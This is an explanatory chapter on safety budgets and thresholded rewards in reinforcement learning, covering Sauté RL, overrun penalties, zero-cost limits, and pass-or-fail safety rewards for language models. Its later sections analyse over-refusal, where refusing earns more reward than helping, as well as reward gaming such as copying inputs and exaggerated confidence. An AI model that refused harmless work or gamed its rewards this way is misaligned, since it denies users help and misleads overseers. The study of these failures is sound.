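Most of the rewards so far treat each moment separately, but some harms matter only once they add up. One X-ray does little damage, while one every day for a year would do a lot, so it makes sense to limit the total. A designer can do this by giving each episode a *safety budget*. Each step has a cost of zero or more, and the episode's total cost must not exceed the budget.

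In the worked example, a budget of 1.7 on total risk would rule out route A, which uses 2.4, and route C, which uses 1.75. Route B uses 1.6, so the vacuum cleaner could wait for at most one step before taking it. If docking brings the only reward, the vacuum cleaner has no reason to wait, just as with a filter. But a budget of 2 would allow route C, and since C is one step shorter than B, a little discounting would make it the best policy despite its high peak risk.

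### Why the agent has to see what is left

Suppose the budget is 1, and the vacuum cleaner comes to a fork where the short way adds 0.6 to its accumulated cost and the long way adds 0.2. If its accumulated cost is 0.3 so far, it can take the short way and stay within the budget, but if it is 0.7, only the long way fits. A policy based on position alone has to make the same choice in both cases, so it will either exceed the budget on some runs or take the long way unnecessarily.

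The reward has the same problem. If a penalty applies once the budget is gone, the reward for crossing a tile depends on what the robot did before it got there, and a Markov decision process doesn't allow that. Adding the remaining budget to the state fixes both problems. Control theorists had used this device for years before Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. (The name is short for "safety augmented".)

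### Sauté RL

The agent starts with a remaining budget z equal to the full budget d. After a step with cost c, the new value is

z′ = (z − c)/γ_c

where γ_c is a discount factor for costs. The division is there because later costs count for less in a discounted sum, so whatever is left goes further. With γ_c = 0.9 and a budget of 10, an agent that spends 1 on every step has (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 left each time, and can go on like that forever. In their experiments Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1, so the budget simply falls by the cost of each step.

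The reward is

task reward, if z is 0 or more

−n, if z is below 0

Costs are never negative, so once the budget is overspent it stays overspent, and the agent gets −n on every step until the episode ends. This is also true with discounting, because dividing a negative remaining budget by γ_c keeps it negative. Unlike the sign rule, this reward gives no bonus for time spent within the limit.

Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite penalty n, the best policy needs only the state and the remaining budget as inputs. As n grows, the best achievable value converges steadily to the best achievable value under an infinite penalty. If the infinite-penalty problem has a solution with a finite value, that solution stays within budget with probability 1 and has the best task performance of any policy that does. The proof assumes, among other things, bounded costs and suitably continuous dynamics.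 It shows that the values converge, but Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings the best policy for a large n may still differ from the one for an infinite n.

With a finite n, accepting a small chance of exceeding the budget can still raise the expected return. Suppose n = 200 and an action gains 1 but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exhausting the budget. With ten steps left, the expected penalty is 0.001 × 200 × 10 = 2, which outweighs the gain. With four steps left, it falls to 0.8, so the action is worth taking. The deterrent therefore weakens towards the end of an episode, as Kwon and colleagues' scaled penalty did for glucose.

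The method changes only the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues tried it with three on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright while avoiding an unsafe angle, with a budget of 30. They trained each agent five times and tested each on 100 episodes. All the agents with the Sauté reward stayed within budget in every test episode. Methods that limit the average cost, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method, went over budget in some episodes.

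Another test removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty. On a double pendulum, the agent left part of its budget unused and did much worse at the task. On the single pendulum, its performance fell only slightly, because every run started from nearly the same position and the agent had used about the same amount of budget by any given moment in each run. A designer who tried only the single pendulum could conclude that the extra input was unnecessary.

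The size of n mattered less than one might expect. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. At 10,000 and 100,000, a few more episodes had poor results in cost and task performance, probably because the task's own costs lie between 0 and 1 and the huge penalty caused numerical problems.

Because the budget is an input, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80, apart from a few overruns. Agents whose training budgets varied at random between 5 and 100 kept to their budgets better.

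The guarantee covers the best policy, which a trained agent may not find. Sootla and colleagues saw agents exceed the budget a few times on harder navigation tasks, and their method does nothing to prevent this during training. Other researchers later compared methods on 16 navigation tasks with a budget of 25. An agent trained with the Sauté reward had an average cost above 25 on six tasks, and its average on the worst task was 40.

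### Charging for the size of an overrun

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) make that comparison in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. They object that the flat penalty is the same no matter how far the agent exceeds the limit. An agent that still exceeds the limit then learns little about how to reduce the excess. They credit this point to Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*.

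Once z is negative, the agent gets −n at each step whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further damage or finish its task. Its best option is then to end the episode early if it can, even by crashing, which is another case of termination bias. The total penalty depends on when the budget runs out, not on how far the agent exceeds it.

Jiang and colleagues also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they keep the task reward throughout and penalise only episodes that go over. On the step that crosses the limit, the agent loses λ times the entire cost so far. After that it loses λ times the cost of each step. An episode with total cost D is therefore worth

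task return, if D is within the limit

task return − λD, if D is over the limit

They also describe a version that penalizes only the accumulated cost above the limit. The table compares the penalties for three episodes with a budget of 25.

| Total cost | Sauté RL | Jiang and colleagues, whole cost | Jiang and colleagues, excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | n per remaining step | 26λ | λ |
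| 50 | n per remaining step | 50λ | 25λ |

Penalizing the agent by its whole accumulated cost once that cost passes the limit gives worse violations larger penalties, but it makes the penalty jump sharply at the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that the agent's value estimates then have to fit that jump. Penalizing only the excess over the limit removes the jump and gives a hinge penalty on the total cost.

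Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with three routes. Two have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The limit on expected cost is 4, and each route must be chosen with a probability of at least 0.1. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty applies to every route in proportion to its cost, so λ has to exceed 2.5 before the third route becomes the best. Their penalty doesn't apply to the third route, so any λ above 1 is enough. Both methods then choose that route 80 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 3.4. (The paper gives 3.8, which doesn't follow from its numbers.) Sauté RL always chooses the third route, for a reward of 3.

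They call this last result too conservative, but whether it is depends on what the limit means. If a cost of 5 is a disaster, the only acceptable policy is to take the low-cost route every time. If the limit applies only to the average cost, the best policy takes the high-cost routes half the time, which earns 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4. Neither penalty leads to this policy.

They also prove that a large enough λ always keeps the expected cost within the limit. It is sufficient for λ to be at least

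(best return with no limit − best return with no overruns) / (limit − highest expected cost from episodes within the limit)

Without the minimum probabilities, this gives 5 for the three routes, which is five times what is needed. If some policy can use up the budget exactly on every run, the denominator is zero and the bound is useless.

On two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, the agent earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. But it also chose only actions whose predicted total cost fit the budget, so the result can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

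### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose an agent can stop or continue at each step, collecting 1 each time it continues, and its total should not exceed 1. Moghimi and Ávila Pires work out the best policy when the limit applies to the average, as in the usual constrained MDP, and the agent can't see its running total. With almost no discounting, the best policy is to continue with probability one half. Half of the runs then end with 0, a quarter with 1 and a quarter with 2 or more, so the average is 1 and the limit is met. An agent that sees its total could continue once and then stop, getting exactly 1 every time. Under a limit on the average, the two policies are equally good.

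Sootla and colleagues designed their double pendulum so that doing the task well conflicts with staying safe. The only randomness in the pendulum's motion came from its starting position. In training, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit of 40 on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In a few episodes they behaved much like an agent with no limit.

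### A limit on the expected excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires replace the limit on the average with

expected value of max(0, total cost − budget) ≤ 0

An episode under budget counts as zero no matter how far under it is, so caution in one episode can't offset an overrun in another. Read literally, this constraint is as strict as Sauté RL's, since the expected excess can be zero only if no episode goes over budget. The two differ in what the agent learns from its overruns, because here an overrun of 1 counts for much less than an overrun of 50.

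The expected excess over a budget depends on the whole distribution of cost, not only its average. If an episode is equally likely to have a cost of 10 or 40, its average cost is 25, which is within a budget of 25, but its expected excess is 7.5. The agent therefore predicts the distribution of future cost, adds the cost already accumulated, and computes the expected excess. It multiplies this excess by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the expected return. Starting budgets vary between 0 and 30 in training, and each has its own weight.

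In practice the method tolerates an expected excess of one millionth. With zero tolerance, the weight could rise but never fall, so one bad period early in training would leave the agent permanently too cautious. On one driving task with a budget of 0, the return was 13.3 with zero tolerance and 26.2 with a tolerance of one millionth.

They tested the method, called utility-constrained policies (UCP), on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks where the limit is usually 25. The table gives results for a task in which a car drives to a series of goals among hazards, with 5,000 test episodes for each version.

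| Limit applies to | Agent sees budget | Budget varied in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Yes | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess | Yes | No | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average | Yes | Yes | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average | Yes | No | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average | No | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

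All five versions pass the benchmark's test of an average cost below 25, but the conventional version in the last row exceeded that limit in almost three episodes out of ten. Multiplying the frequency of overruns by their average size gives an expected excess of 6.7 for that version and 0.6 for full UCP, whose return was 9 per cent lower. On the twelve navigation tasks that involve goals, buttons or pushing, the versions that limit average cost exceeded the limit in 28 to 52 per cent of episodes, and full UCP did so in 8 to 21 per cent.

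One task, in which a robot had to circle an area without leaving it, comes close to the rare disaster that critics of averages worry about. An agent with a limit on the average had a mean cost of 4.5 and went over budget in 0.2 per cent of episodes, but the cost in those episodes averaged 300. UCP had a similar mean cost, 5.0, and went over budget just as rarely, but its overruns averaged 26.

UCP also earned far more than earlier methods on the navigation tasks. Of the seven methods it was compared with on the driving task, the best one that kept its average cost under 25 had a return of 18.7. The excess constraint can't account for most of UCP's lead, because the conventional version in the table's last row earned even more. Moghimi and Ávila Pires included that version to show this. It shares UCP's other improvements, such as predicting whole distributions and learning from ten steps of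 reward at a time.

A limit on the excess can make small overruns more common. On a task where a four-legged robot must run without speeding, UCP went over the limit in 39.5 per cent of episodes and the conventional version in 25.7 per cent, but UCP's overruns averaged 27.6 against 42.3. This is an improvement if a total cost of 26 is nearly as good as 25, but not if 25 is the point where something breaks.

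On the speed-limit tasks, agents also tended to run too fast at first, use up the budget and then slow down. That may be fine if the budget represents wear on a motor. But a limit on total cost doesn't control when the agent incurs it or which kinds of harm it comes from, so a designer who cares about either has to limit it separately. In another experiment, hazards, touching vases and moving vases each had a budget of 15. The car earned slightly more reward than with one combined budget of 25, and its total cost fell from 17.2 to 12.5.

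### Exact solutions and what they cost

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, study the mirror image of the problem, in which the danger is a total reward that is too low. They value a total of x as

x − λ × max(0, t − x)

where t is a fixed threshold. With t = 10 and λ = 1.5, a certain total of 10 is worth 10. An even chance of 5 or 16 has a higher average, 10.5, but is worth only 6.75.

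Penalising the variance of the total instead makes the best policy avoid reward after an unusually good run, because further reward then adds more to the variance than to the average. Counting only the squared deviations below the average doesn't always fix this, since a higher average puts the poor outcomes further below it. A fixed threshold avoids the problem because every unit above t counts in full.

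Baier and colleagues find the best policy exactly by copying every state for each possible running total up to t. The reward for a step is the change it makes in the penalised total, so each unit earned counts as 1 + λ below t and 1 above it. The same construction works for any easily computed penalty below t, including a flat one.

The number of states grows in proportion to the threshold t. For a model of eight computers electing a leader, a threshold of 13 increased the number of states from 18 million to 240 million, and the calculation took 40 minutes. A threshold of a million has only seven digits but could require a million copies of every state. A fundamentally faster method is unlikely to exist. Even for a system that makes no choices and never returns to an earlier state, deciding whether the penalised value reaches a given level is PP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to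 find an efficient solution. Neural networks avoid the copying by generalising from one running total to another, but they don't guarantee an exact answer.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also charge for changes, in tasks that never end. Their state includes the accumulated violation z, and each step from z to z′ earns

task reward + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

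Φ is zero while z is at or below zero, then curves upwards, and becomes a straight line beyond a chosen point. If the line starts at z = 10 and has a slope of 2, the first unit of violation adds 0.1 to the penalty, the tenth adds 1.9, and each later unit adds 2. The penalty for a step therefore stays bounded, whereas Sauté RL's ideal penalty is infinite.

This looks like the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, and the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. But Φ of the final state remains as a penalty, so the added reward can change the best policy, as intended. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Yu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With a hundred times as many steps, the bound on violation per step falls to about a tenth. However, z can also go below zero, so an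 agent can offset later violations by being careful early on. The method in effect limits an average, with the weakness described above.

### Why learned policies break limits near the boundary

If the budget restricts the agent at all, the best permitted policy usually lies close to the limit, so a small error in the estimated cost is enough to cross it. Feng (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, attributes excessive violations to maximizing task performance in every policy update. The algorithm uses a limited sample of episodes to estimate whether a policy meets the constraint, and these estimates are least reliable near the limit, where errors matter most.

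An algorithm that maximizes reward tends to pick a policy whose cost it has underestimated, as happens with misjudged actions under a learned risk estimate. Feng's method therefore includes the risk of violation in the update, which prioritizes the constraint when a violation is likely and the task otherwise. In the best case, it cut violations by 99 per cent compared with leading methods, at comparable task performance.

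### A limit of zero

When any violation counts as a failure, the budget is zero. *SB-TRPO* explains why many existing methods fail in this setting. A Lagrangian weight can rise but never fall, as in UCP with zero tolerance, because cost can't be below zero. CPO, by contrast, reduces cost and ignores reward while its policy exceeds the limit, which often leads to a policy that is safe because it does very little. Improving that policy would usually require accepting some cost for a while, which CPO doesn't permit.

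*SB-TRPO* limits how far each update can change the policy and estimates the largest cost reduction possible within that limit. The update must achieve at least a fraction β of that reduction, normally 0.75, and raises reward as far as these constraints allow. If the best step for safety would lower the cost by 2 and the best step for reward would raise the cost by 1, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so it combines five-sixths of the safety step with one-sixth of the reward step. At β = 1 the method becomes CPO. Once the cost can't fall any further, the update goes entirely towards reward.

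The paper's experiments used eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. For three of them, the table shows the share of episodes without a violation and the average reward when any episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Method | Point Goal: no violation | Reward | Point Button: no violation | Reward | Car Circle: no violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SB-TRPO* | 68% | 1.6 | 47% | 0.9 | 99% | 7.5 |
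| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 76% | −2.4 | 99% | 1.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 47% | 1.3 | 18% | 0.6 | 86% | 7.5 |

CPO was at least as safe as SB-TRPO on all three tasks, but its negative rewards mean that it barely performed the first two. SB-TRPO made progress on all three but was still far from its target of zero, with a violation in more than half of the Point Button episodes. Changing β between 0.6 and 0.9 traded safety for reward at a nearly constant rate.

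With a budget of 0, UCP had a lower average cost than *SB-TRPO* on seven of the same eight tasks and a higher return on six. On Car Goal, UCP had a return of 3.5 at a cost of 3.1, while *SB-TRPO* had a return of 2.1 at a cost of 18. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained and measured their agents differently. Even UCP had an average cost above zero on most of these tasks, which violates a zero-cost constraint.

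## Language and vision models rewarded by a thresholded score

Language models also learn from rewards. Usually, the model writes a response to a prompt, the response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second model, a program that runs tests, or a comparison with a known answer. A cut-off turns the score into pass or fail. With a cut-off of 0.8, a response that scores 0.81 gets the full reward and one that scores 0.79 gets nothing.

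Language and vision models usually get one reward for a whole response or conversation, so they can't collect +1 for each step of waiting. But a pass-or-fail reward still doesn't measure how good or bad a response is, and it can make refusing the most rewarding choice.

The first two experiments below concern answer quality, not safety. They are relevant because the researchers trained with several cut-offs and measured the effect, while each of the safety studies that follow describes a single rule.

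### Cut-offs that pass almost everything or almost nothing

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model must infer a simulated user's taste in films. Each film has scores on several attributes, and the user gives each attribute a hidden weight between 0 and 1. The model repeatedly asks which of two films the user prefers, then estimates the weights. Its score is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when the two lists are in proportion. The model gets a reward of 1 if the similarity is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise.

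They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model at four cut-offs. The table shows the percentage of 300 test cases in which the similarity exceeded the cut-off. In the second version, training conversations ended early if the model's estimate kept getting worse.

| Cut-off | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.33 | 42.00 | 33.67 | 4.33 |
| PPO with early stopping | 63.00 | 49.00 | 37.67 | 3.67 |

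Zou and colleagues explain that with a cut-off below about 0.80, the model gets a reward almost all the time, so the reward no longer distinguishes good estimates. A very high cut-off makes rewards too rare for PPO to learn from.

Under GRPO, which the driving study used, the model learns nothing from a prompt if the sampled responses all pass or all fail. With five responses per prompt, this happens 6 per cent of the time at a pass rate of 50 per cent, and 82 per cent of the time at a pass rate of 4 or 96 per cent.

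The table supports only half of the explanation, because the lowest cut-off it includes, 0.85, gave the highest score. But there is some reason to distrust that score, since a cut-off of 0.85 could reward a model that had learned little about the user. If the hidden weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that gives every attribute the same weight reaches an average similarity of at least about 0.87 without asking any questions.

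The fall from 55.33 to 4.33 also overstates the damage to learning, because the cut-off changed in the test as well as in training. Even a fixed model would pass less often at 0.95 than at 0.85. The second row of the table gives some evidence that learning did suffer. Early stopping raised the score by 4 to 8 points at the three lower cut-offs but not at 0.95, as expected if the model had almost no reward to learn from.

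### Training with one cut-off and testing with another

A cleaner test is to train models with different cut-offs and measure them all against the same standards. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* with a vision model that draws a box around the main object in a photograph. The score is the area where the drawn box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A drawn box of the correct size and shape scores 0.5 if it is off to one side by a third of its width, and 0.75 if it is off by a seventh.

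One version of the model got a reward of 1 for any box that scored above 0.5, another got it for any box that scored above 0.75, and a third got the score itself as its reward. The table shows the approximate share of images on which each version's box scored above each of three test levels.

| Reward in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
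| Pass or fail at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All three versions did equally well at the loosest level. At 0.75, the version trained with a cut-off of 0.5 fell far behind, because its reward had never increased when it improved a box that already passed. At 0.9, the version trained on the continuous score did clearly better than both versions trained with cut-offs. Drawing more sample boxes per image during training didn't close the gap, because more samples couldn't restore the information the cut-off had removed.

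The stricter cut-off did no harm at the looser test level, unlike the tighter limit in the vacuum cleaner example. A box that meets the 0.75 cut-off also meets the 0.5 one. The vision model makes a single prediction, so it can't make up for one bad step with several good ones, as the robot does on route C.

The comparison isolates the effect of the reward well, because the training method for the continuous score reduces to the one used for the other two versions when the reward is pass-or-fail. The method maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a pass-or-fail reward has the same outcome at every threshold.

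The method divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. Suppose four boxes score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets 0.05. Three share the credit between 0.2 and 0.4, two share it between 0.4 and 0.6, and the best box gets all of it between 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.52. The best box therefore gets more than ten times the weight of the worst, although its score is only 4.5 times as high.

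A continuous reward doesn't guarantee good results without this weighting. Two standard methods that maximise the average score, including GRPO, did worse with the same reward. On the hardest images, their average overlap was about 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the new method.

The emphasis on rare successes could be a drawback where safety is the aim. In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a language model to make programs run faster. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed relative to the original. With the two standard methods, the model learned early to copy the input, which is almost always correct and scores 1, and it never moved on from this reliable policy. A better policy existed under the same reward, since the new method reached an average score of 2.92. The new method produced faster programs but also more incorrect ones. That is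 a good trade when someone can test many programs and keep the fastest, but not when each failure does harm.

### A verdict of plus or minus one on safety

In *RUBAS*, a guard model gives the +1 or −1 verdict by judging whether each response is safe. The models it judges can call tools, for example to search the web or manage files. A response that runs out of space before it finishes gets −0.5 instead.

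The alternative is a *rubric*, a checklist of yes-or-no checks written for each task, such as whether the model called a required tool. The checks cover four areas: the choice of tools, the inputs passed to them, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. The score for each area is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of checks passed, so a model that passes 80 per cent of the checks by weight gets 0.6. The reward is a weighted average of the area scores. If the model fails a check marked as non-negotiable, the whole area gets a penalty score, so the graded reward still includes some hard limits.

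The table compares the two rewards on three models. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The tool-use score comes from a separate test of ordinary function calls, and higher is better.

| Model | Reward | Average risk | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No extra training | 52.7% | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Guard model, ±1 | 26.0% | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric | 15.9% | 79.5 |
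| Qwen3-14B | No extra training | 54.8% | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Guard model, ±1 | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Rubric | 24.8% | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | No extra training | 37.1% | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Guard model, ±1 | 20.7% | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Rubric | 28.2% | 71.0 |

The pass-or-fail verdict roughly halved the risk on both Qwen models. The rubric reduced it much further on the smaller model but only slightly further on the larger one. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the guard model left the model repeating text or failing to call tools, and two further training runs ended the same way. A designer who looked only at the safety benchmarks would still have picked this broken model over the one trained with the rubric, because its risk score was lower. A model that can't use tools can do little harm with them.

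These results can't show how much of the rubric's advantage comes from using a graded score, because the rubric also checks things that the guard model's verdict leaves out, such as helpfulness and whether the model used the right tools. A fairer test would apply a cut-off to the rubric's own score and train on the result.

### When refusing is the best response

Rewarding a model only for a safety verdict encourages it to refuse too often. Suppose a request is harmless but sounds risky, and the guard model would accept a helpful answer with probability p. The helpful answer then has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A plain refusal is almost certain to pass, so its expected reward is about 1. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the verdict on the helpful answer is in any doubt, however useful that answer would have been.

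To make helping worthwhile, the designer would have to add a bonus of more than 2(1 − p), which is 0.2 if the guard model accepts nine in ten helpful answers and 1 if it accepts half. The guard-model baseline has no such bonus. The model also had little practice at being helpful, because 2,000 of the 2,353 training requests were harmful and only 118 were harmless.

A rule-based baseline in the same study avoids this by using labels. For a harmful request, it rewards a refusal without tool calls. For a harmless one, it gives a reward of 1 for any tool call, even a pointless one, and nothing for a refusal. It also needs every training request to be labeled as harmful, sensitive or harmless. The paper warns that such coarse rewards may encourage overly conservative refusals.

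The evidence for that warning is indirect. The guard-trained Qwen models scored within half a point of the rubric-trained ones on tool use, so they hadn't started refusing everything. But ordinary function calls seldom sound dangerous, so this test wouldn't detect a model that refuses harmless requests about topics such as medicines or computer security.

Removing either of two parts of the rubric made the model safer but less useful. Without the helpfulness checks, the tool-use score fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly. Without the checks on tool inputs, the tool-use score fell by 3.8 points and safety rose by 6.2. This pattern is another hint of excessive caution, though worse tool use could have other causes.

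A model can also do something between complying and refusing. When a user asked to clear "unnecessary files", most of the baseline models deleted possibly unrecoverable files, while the rubric-trained model asked for confirmation first. A guard model that judges only safety would give that question the same +1 as a flat refusal, so the reward wouldn't teach the model being trained which is more useful.

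Another way to limit overcaution is to apply the fixed penalty only in dangerous situations. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* does this for emotional support. Human experts label each conversation's risk, and any sign of self-harm counts as high risk. Separate reward terms cover the person's improvement and how well the strategy suits the problem. The high-risk penalty doesn't push the model to treat ordinary sadness as an emergency. However, a model trained this way won't switch to a safe strategy if it misses a warning sign.

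### A graded score with a safety gate

Grading risk doesn't by itself stop needless refusals, which is why *SafeCap* multiplies usefulness by a factor for risk instead of subtracting a penalty.

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, combine multiplication with a cut-off. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. A separate agent learns to choose among 11 ways of rewriting the model's instructions after each unsatisfactory response. A judge model scores each new response for quality q and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward is

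q⁶ × s⁴, if every critical safety score is at least the cut-off

0, otherwise

The paper gives 0.8 as an example of the cut-off. The critical scores cover specific harms such as hate or violence. (The exponents come from a setting called α, but it balances quality against safety and isn't a risk limit.)

A refusal with perfect safety but a quality of only 0.5 earns 0.016. A useful answer with a quality of 0.95 and a safety of 0.9 earns 0.48, so the agent should prefer it. But if one of the useful answer's critical scores is 0.79, it earns 0, which is less than the refusal earns.

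The gate matters most just below the cut-off, where a response with perfect quality and a safety of 0.79 would otherwise earn 0.39. It has less effect on clearly unsafe responses, because the formula already gives them little. A response with a quality of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 would earn only 0.07 without the gate. All responses below the cut-off earn the same, so the agent's reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a dangerous answer.

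This design could also create survival bias, because rewards are never negative and the process stops once all scores reach 0.9. If the agent adds up its rewards over several attempts, three responses with scores of 0.89 bring 0.94 in total, while one response with scores of 0.95 brings 0.60 and ends the episode. The trained agent shows no sign of having learned to delay, since it needed about 3.7 attempts on average, compared with roughly 4.5 to 5.2 for most of the fixed strategies.

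Orme and colleagues tested the method on four small language models, including some without safety training, using 600 prompts across 12 categories of harm. The average score from the formula rose from 0.305 without safeguards to 0.818 with the method. Most of this gain came from revising responses repeatedly, since the best fixed way of rewriting the instructions reached 0.807 even without a learned choice between strategies. They don't report a comparison without the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

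The test can't measure needless refusals either, because the prompts come from categories where refusing is often right. The same judge model provides the reward and the final score, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly. Orme and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on a single judge.

### Setting the threshold from an error tolerance

A designer has to choose all these cut-offs. Rodriguez and Rohrbach instead calculate the threshold from the model's answers and the share of errors a user will tolerate. The model states its confidence in each answer, and the user accepts only those with confidence above the threshold, leaving the rest to a person or a stronger model.

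To find the threshold, the method sorts a batch of answers by confidence and accepts as many as possible from the top while keeping the error rate within the tolerance. Suppose six answers have these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the user tolerates no errors, the threshold is 0.80 and three answers pass. If the user tolerates 20 per cent, the threshold is 0.60 and five pass, one of them wrong.

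The reward is then the distance between the confidence and the threshold, raised to a power, with the sign described earlier. With a threshold of 0.5 and a power of 2, a correct answer receives (0.7 − 0.5)² = +0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3. A confidence of 0.9 is twice as far from the threshold as 0.7, so the reward is four times as large, at +0.16. A wrong answer receives the same amounts with the opposite sign.

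The method uses several error tolerances at once, so one answer can be rewarded under one threshold and penalized under another. In the table, the wrong answer at 0.70 earns +0.01 for being below the strict threshold and −0.01 for being above the looser one.

Taken alone, this reward would still train the model to exaggerate. If an answer is correct with probability q, its expected reward is 2q − 1 times the signed power of the distance. For a fixed threshold, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 1 when q is above one half and at a confidence of 0 when q is below it. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 1 in an answer that has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The threshold affects how strongly the reward pushes confidence up or down, but not the direction. With a power of 1, it doesn't affect the strength either, just as α drops out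 of the signed margin when episodes have a fixed length.

Two further rewards counter this by encouraging varied confidence values. The first divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gives a positive reward for confidence values in bins that hold less than their share of answers. The second favors confidence values that are rare among the other answers. The full reward also includes an older term based on squared error, under which the best confidence equals the true probability of being right.

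The varied confidence values matter because a threshold can't separate answers with the same confidence. If a model gives 0.9 to all its best answers and 8 per cent of them are wrong, a user who tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent can't accept any of them.

On mathematics questions, a model trained with the squared-error term but without the new rewards could answer 0.8 per cent of questions at a 5 per cent error rate. Adding the new rewards raised this share to 42.4 per cent. Overall accuracy was 73.1 per cent in both cases, so the gain came from better selection of which answers to trust. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the share rose from 34.7 to 74.7 per cent. A smaller model from another family gained much less in mathematics, rising from 0 to 0.7 per cent, but at a 10 per cent error rate its share rose from 0 to 37.7 per cent.

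Removing parts of the reward confirms that the threshold term and the variety terms depend on each other. Without the threshold term, the share of mathematics questions answered at 5 per cent error fell from 42.4 to 16.3 per cent. Without the reward for using all the bins, it fell to 20.1 per cent. Without the squared-error term, it fell only to 40.3 per cent.

These figures use thresholds calculated from the test answers, after checking which were correct. In real use, someone has to set the threshold from earlier answers, and the error rate on new questions could be higher than the tolerance.

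The threshold also has to be updated as the model changes during training. Calculating it from 32 answers to a single question gave a share of 0 per cent, because so few answers make the threshold unstable. A batch of 384 current answers gave the best result, and 2,304 current answers gave 28.7 per cent. Stores of 5,000 or 10,000 answers that included older ones also gave 0 per cent. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that the older answers no longer reflected the model's knowledge or how it expressed confidence.

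A threshold that is updated during training still depends on a setting that someone must choose. In the film-preference task, Zou and colleagues also tried ending training conversations when the model's estimates changed by less than a threshold. Every six training steps, they reset this threshold to a chosen percentile of the recent changes in those estimates. The 60th percentile gave a score of 60.33, compared with 42.00 for ordinary PPO, but the 40th gave 44.33 and the 80th gave 43.67.
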